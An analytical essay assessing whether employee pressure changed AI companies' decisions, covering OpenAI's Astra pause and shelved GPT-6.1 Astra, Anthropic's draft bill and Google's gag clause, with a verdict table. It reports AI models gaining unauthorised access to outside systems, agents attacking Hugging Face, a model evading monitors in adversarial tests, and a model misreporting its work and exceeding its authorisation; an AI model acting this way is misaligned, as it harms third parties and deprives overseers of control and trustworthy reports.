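Safety staff may have influenced the pause more through the evaluations behind that rating than they could have through a petition.

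### The Hugging Face breach as a rival cause

A source told Axios that July's breach of Hugging Face began a broader shift in how AI companies thought about safely building more capable models. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, another Axios report, states that the breach prompted OpenAI to pause some of its development.

OpenAI gave a slightly different explanation. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Although Astra had not taken part in the attack, executives who had just watched their agents attack another company had good reason to take an alarming cyber evaluation seriously.

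The breach also makes staff influence harder to judge, because it probably alarmed researchers and executives at the same time. Staff concern and a pause would then have coincided even if executives had ignored their staff. The breach may instead have alarmed researchers, who then persuaded executives to act. The public chronology fits both explanations. Messages showing that executives had planned to continue but changed their minds after researchers objected would be strong evidence of staff influence, while a decision made within hours of the test results would suggest that the results alone were enough to prompt it.

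Anthropic is a rough comparison. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and some of its researchers were very worried about AI. Yet four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Staff concern therefore did not lead directly to the same decision. This is weak evidence, because the two companies had different models and test results, and Anthropic later accepted some delays.

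### What OpenAI restricted, and what it didn't

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days. It kept the model's strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also described stricter isolation for Astra and similar models, encryption of the saved copies, monitoring of everything the models did internally, and an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use.

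Most of these measures closely fit the Critical rating, but they do much less to address the objection that some staff and outside researchers cared about most, that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and released the model anyway. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external uses in which Astra operates other software, which it said required significant computing power. This partly addresses the objection, but it relies on monitoring a model that can sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests.

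Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had campaigned inside OpenAI for limits on less readable designs, but their proposal concerned future models, so the release doesn't prove that executives rejected it. The release does suggest that a measured cyber risk affected the terms of the launch more than a concern about how the model was built, perhaps because OpenAI's framework contained a threshold for cyber risk. Staff who want a particular restriction may do better to get the relevant test into the framework before anyone knows which model will fail it.

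### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

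Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. This was a specific reason based on the company's own tests, and the faults were serious in a model meant to do complicated work with less human help. OpenAI had planned to use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

OpenAI's earlier statements support this explanation. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and had received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra. A simple rule against releasing a model that behaves worse than the last one would explain both decisions, but it would have to exclude monitorability, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite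 a decline in that measure.

Staff made no public demand about GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives certainly knew about the petition on pacing and Jacob Coxon's criticism, and shelving a model is the sort of caution these critics wanted. But this general pressure had been building for weeks while OpenAI released other models. It introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week before the announcement, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

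Having other models to sell also made it easier for OpenAI to be cautious. It made its announcement a day before its annual developers' conference, where it launched GPT-6.1 Sol instead, at a fifth of Astra's price, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Giving up a planned flagship was still a sacrifice, but the company had a new model to show its customers.

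Jain also said "there's a trade-off" in safety and alignment, and a model that narrowly missed the bar might have passed if executives had set it a little lower. Outside scrutiny could have affected where they set it. Officials and researchers had been watching OpenAI closely since the Hugging Face breach, and the company had disclosed further incidents, including one in which an experimental model accessed an Australian health database. Another accident involving a model that exceeded its instructions would have been much more damaging in September than a year earlier.

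Only some of the political pressure favoured caution. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies' safety practices, and OpenAI may have known this before newspapers reported the inquiry on 30 September. But the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said earlier that month that "the Chinese won't pause", so America couldn't either. The voluntary White House agreement on safeguards came a day after OpenAI's announcement, so it could have influenced the announcement only if the company was already preparing for the agreement.

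The failed tests explain the decision best, and scrutiny may have made OpenAI less willing to overlook them. Staff pressure could have done the same, but no public evidence shows that it did. If the results alone made it 90% likely that the company would shelve the model, pressure could have raised that probability by at most 10 percentage points.

### Is the record "remarkable"?

Wiblin is much more optimistic about pressure on AI companies. In November 2026 he called its record "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort that has gone into it". He was counting pressure from investigative journalists, experts and advocates as well as from staff who object internally or resign. He credits both the companies' fear of losing talent and the many people inside them who "legitimately want to do the right thing".

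An executive who already wants to act responsibly may correct a mistake once a critic points it out, but she might not agree to delay a launch she believes is safe.

One of his main examples of company misconduct is Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a company from training a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a particular court in Washington. An order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much of the frontier AI legislation in California, Illinois and New York.

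Critics attacked the proposal online. Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, though he blamed communication, and the company said it would rewrite the section on state laws. According to Wiblin, Anthropic was willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt training or deployment themselves. The concession left out the power to halt AI development, which Wiblin considers the most important issue in AI regulation.

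This is good evidence that public criticism can change a company's policy. It is weaker evidence about staff pressure, because Wiblin mentions no employee campaign, complains that Anthropic's private lobbying had made it very hard for insiders to object, and urges them to start doing so.

The concession Google made that autumn is easier to connect to its employees. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also resigned over military work, published the clause from his own agreement the same day. Dozens of current employees then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform.

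Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts. Existing contracts did not change.

Kirsch said he had raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had happened, which suggests that publicity mattered. But Google did not say that the protest was the reason, and "recently" does not establish when it changed the terms for new hires. The clause also had little force in some disputes, because British law already voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The protest very plausibly had an effect, but Google gave up much less than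 it would have by postponing a model.

Most of the known successes concerned contracts, employment terms or policies, not launches. Maven was a commercial contract, OpenAI's exit agreements and Google's clause were employment terms, and Anthropic's draft bill and the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators were policies. Among launches, "adult mode" is the best candidate for a decision that staff pressure changed, but OpenAI had several other reasons to shelve it.

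In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Wiblin's colleague Rodriguez lists similar wins for people who want safer AI: California's law, the companies' decision to let independent evaluators test their models, and then-pending proposals in Congress to slow AI development. All of these could affect later launches, but none is a case of a company delaying or dropping a launch.

Wiblin could fairly reply that policies matter more than any single release date. One policy could influence every launch for years if evaluators publish a finding that executives would have hidden. He also values public pressure because governments may act too slowly. Companies have moved fast on employment terms. OpenAI began to withdraw its exit clause within days of the press report, and Google took nine days to deal with its own. There is no equally quick and well-documented response to a demand to postpone a flagship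 model.

Press coverage can also make staff pressure look more effective than it is, because failures attract less attention. Suppose staff press for 40 changes and get four, and journalists report all four successes but only six of the 36 failures. Someone who reads the coverage will think staff succeed 40% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

Private pressure can produce the opposite error. If staff obtained eight further changes that nobody reported, the true rate would be 12 out of 48, or 25%. Outsiders can't estimate either number with any confidence, so Wiblin's successes don't establish a success rate, and the lack of a documented case doesn't prove that staff never prevented a launch.

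Companies also make it harder to count the decisions that staff pressure changed, because they take credit for caution. OpenAI attributed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to its extremely high safety standards. That explanation may be true, but it was useful to a company under investigation and preparing to sell shares, whether executives had acted because of the tests, the scrutiny or their own staff. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits.

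Campaigners have a similar incentive to claim success when a company changes course. Wiblin wants more people to put pressure on AI companies, and readers who thought pressure never worked would be unlikely to join them. The evidence supports his claim fairly well for employment terms and company policies. Among the best-known disputes over launches, staff pressure plausibly changed the decision in one, while in several others the company's own tests explain the decision better than staff demands do.

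The table gives a verdict on the effect of staff pressure, as distinct from pressure by investors, officials or the press.

| Case | Company's decision | Main evidence or rival cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven, 2018 | Did not renew the contract | Clear prior demand; an executive reportedly cited the backlash | Shown |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Brought Altman back | Clear demand, but investors wanted the same | Plausible |
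| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Launched on schedule | Staff complaints did not extend the week of testing | Unsupported |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Withdrew the equity threat | Altman responded directly to the press disclosure | Shown, at least for speed |
| ChatGPT's "adult mode" | Put it on indefinite hold | Internal opposition, but also a new strategy and worried investors | Plausible |
| Beiermeister's dismissal | Fired an opponent of "adult mode" | She and OpenAI dispute the reason | Unknown whether it was retaliation |
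| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Signed it | Turner's campaign failed | Unsupported |
| Astra's partial pause | Paused some work in August | Possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face breach | Unsupported |
| Astra's restricted release | Limited access to cyber capabilities | Restrictions matched the Critical rating | Unsupported |
| Amodei's essay after Coxon's post | Called for slower progress and admitted evaluators | Other causes were already building | Plausible for timing |
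| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved the October release | Failed alignment tests, perhaps reinforced by scrutiny | Unsupported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Promised a partial rewrite | Public criticism; any staff role is not public | Unknown |
| Google's lifetime gag clause | Dropped it for new hires and said it would not enforce it against leavers | Staff protest and publicity, but the legal value was limited | Plausible |
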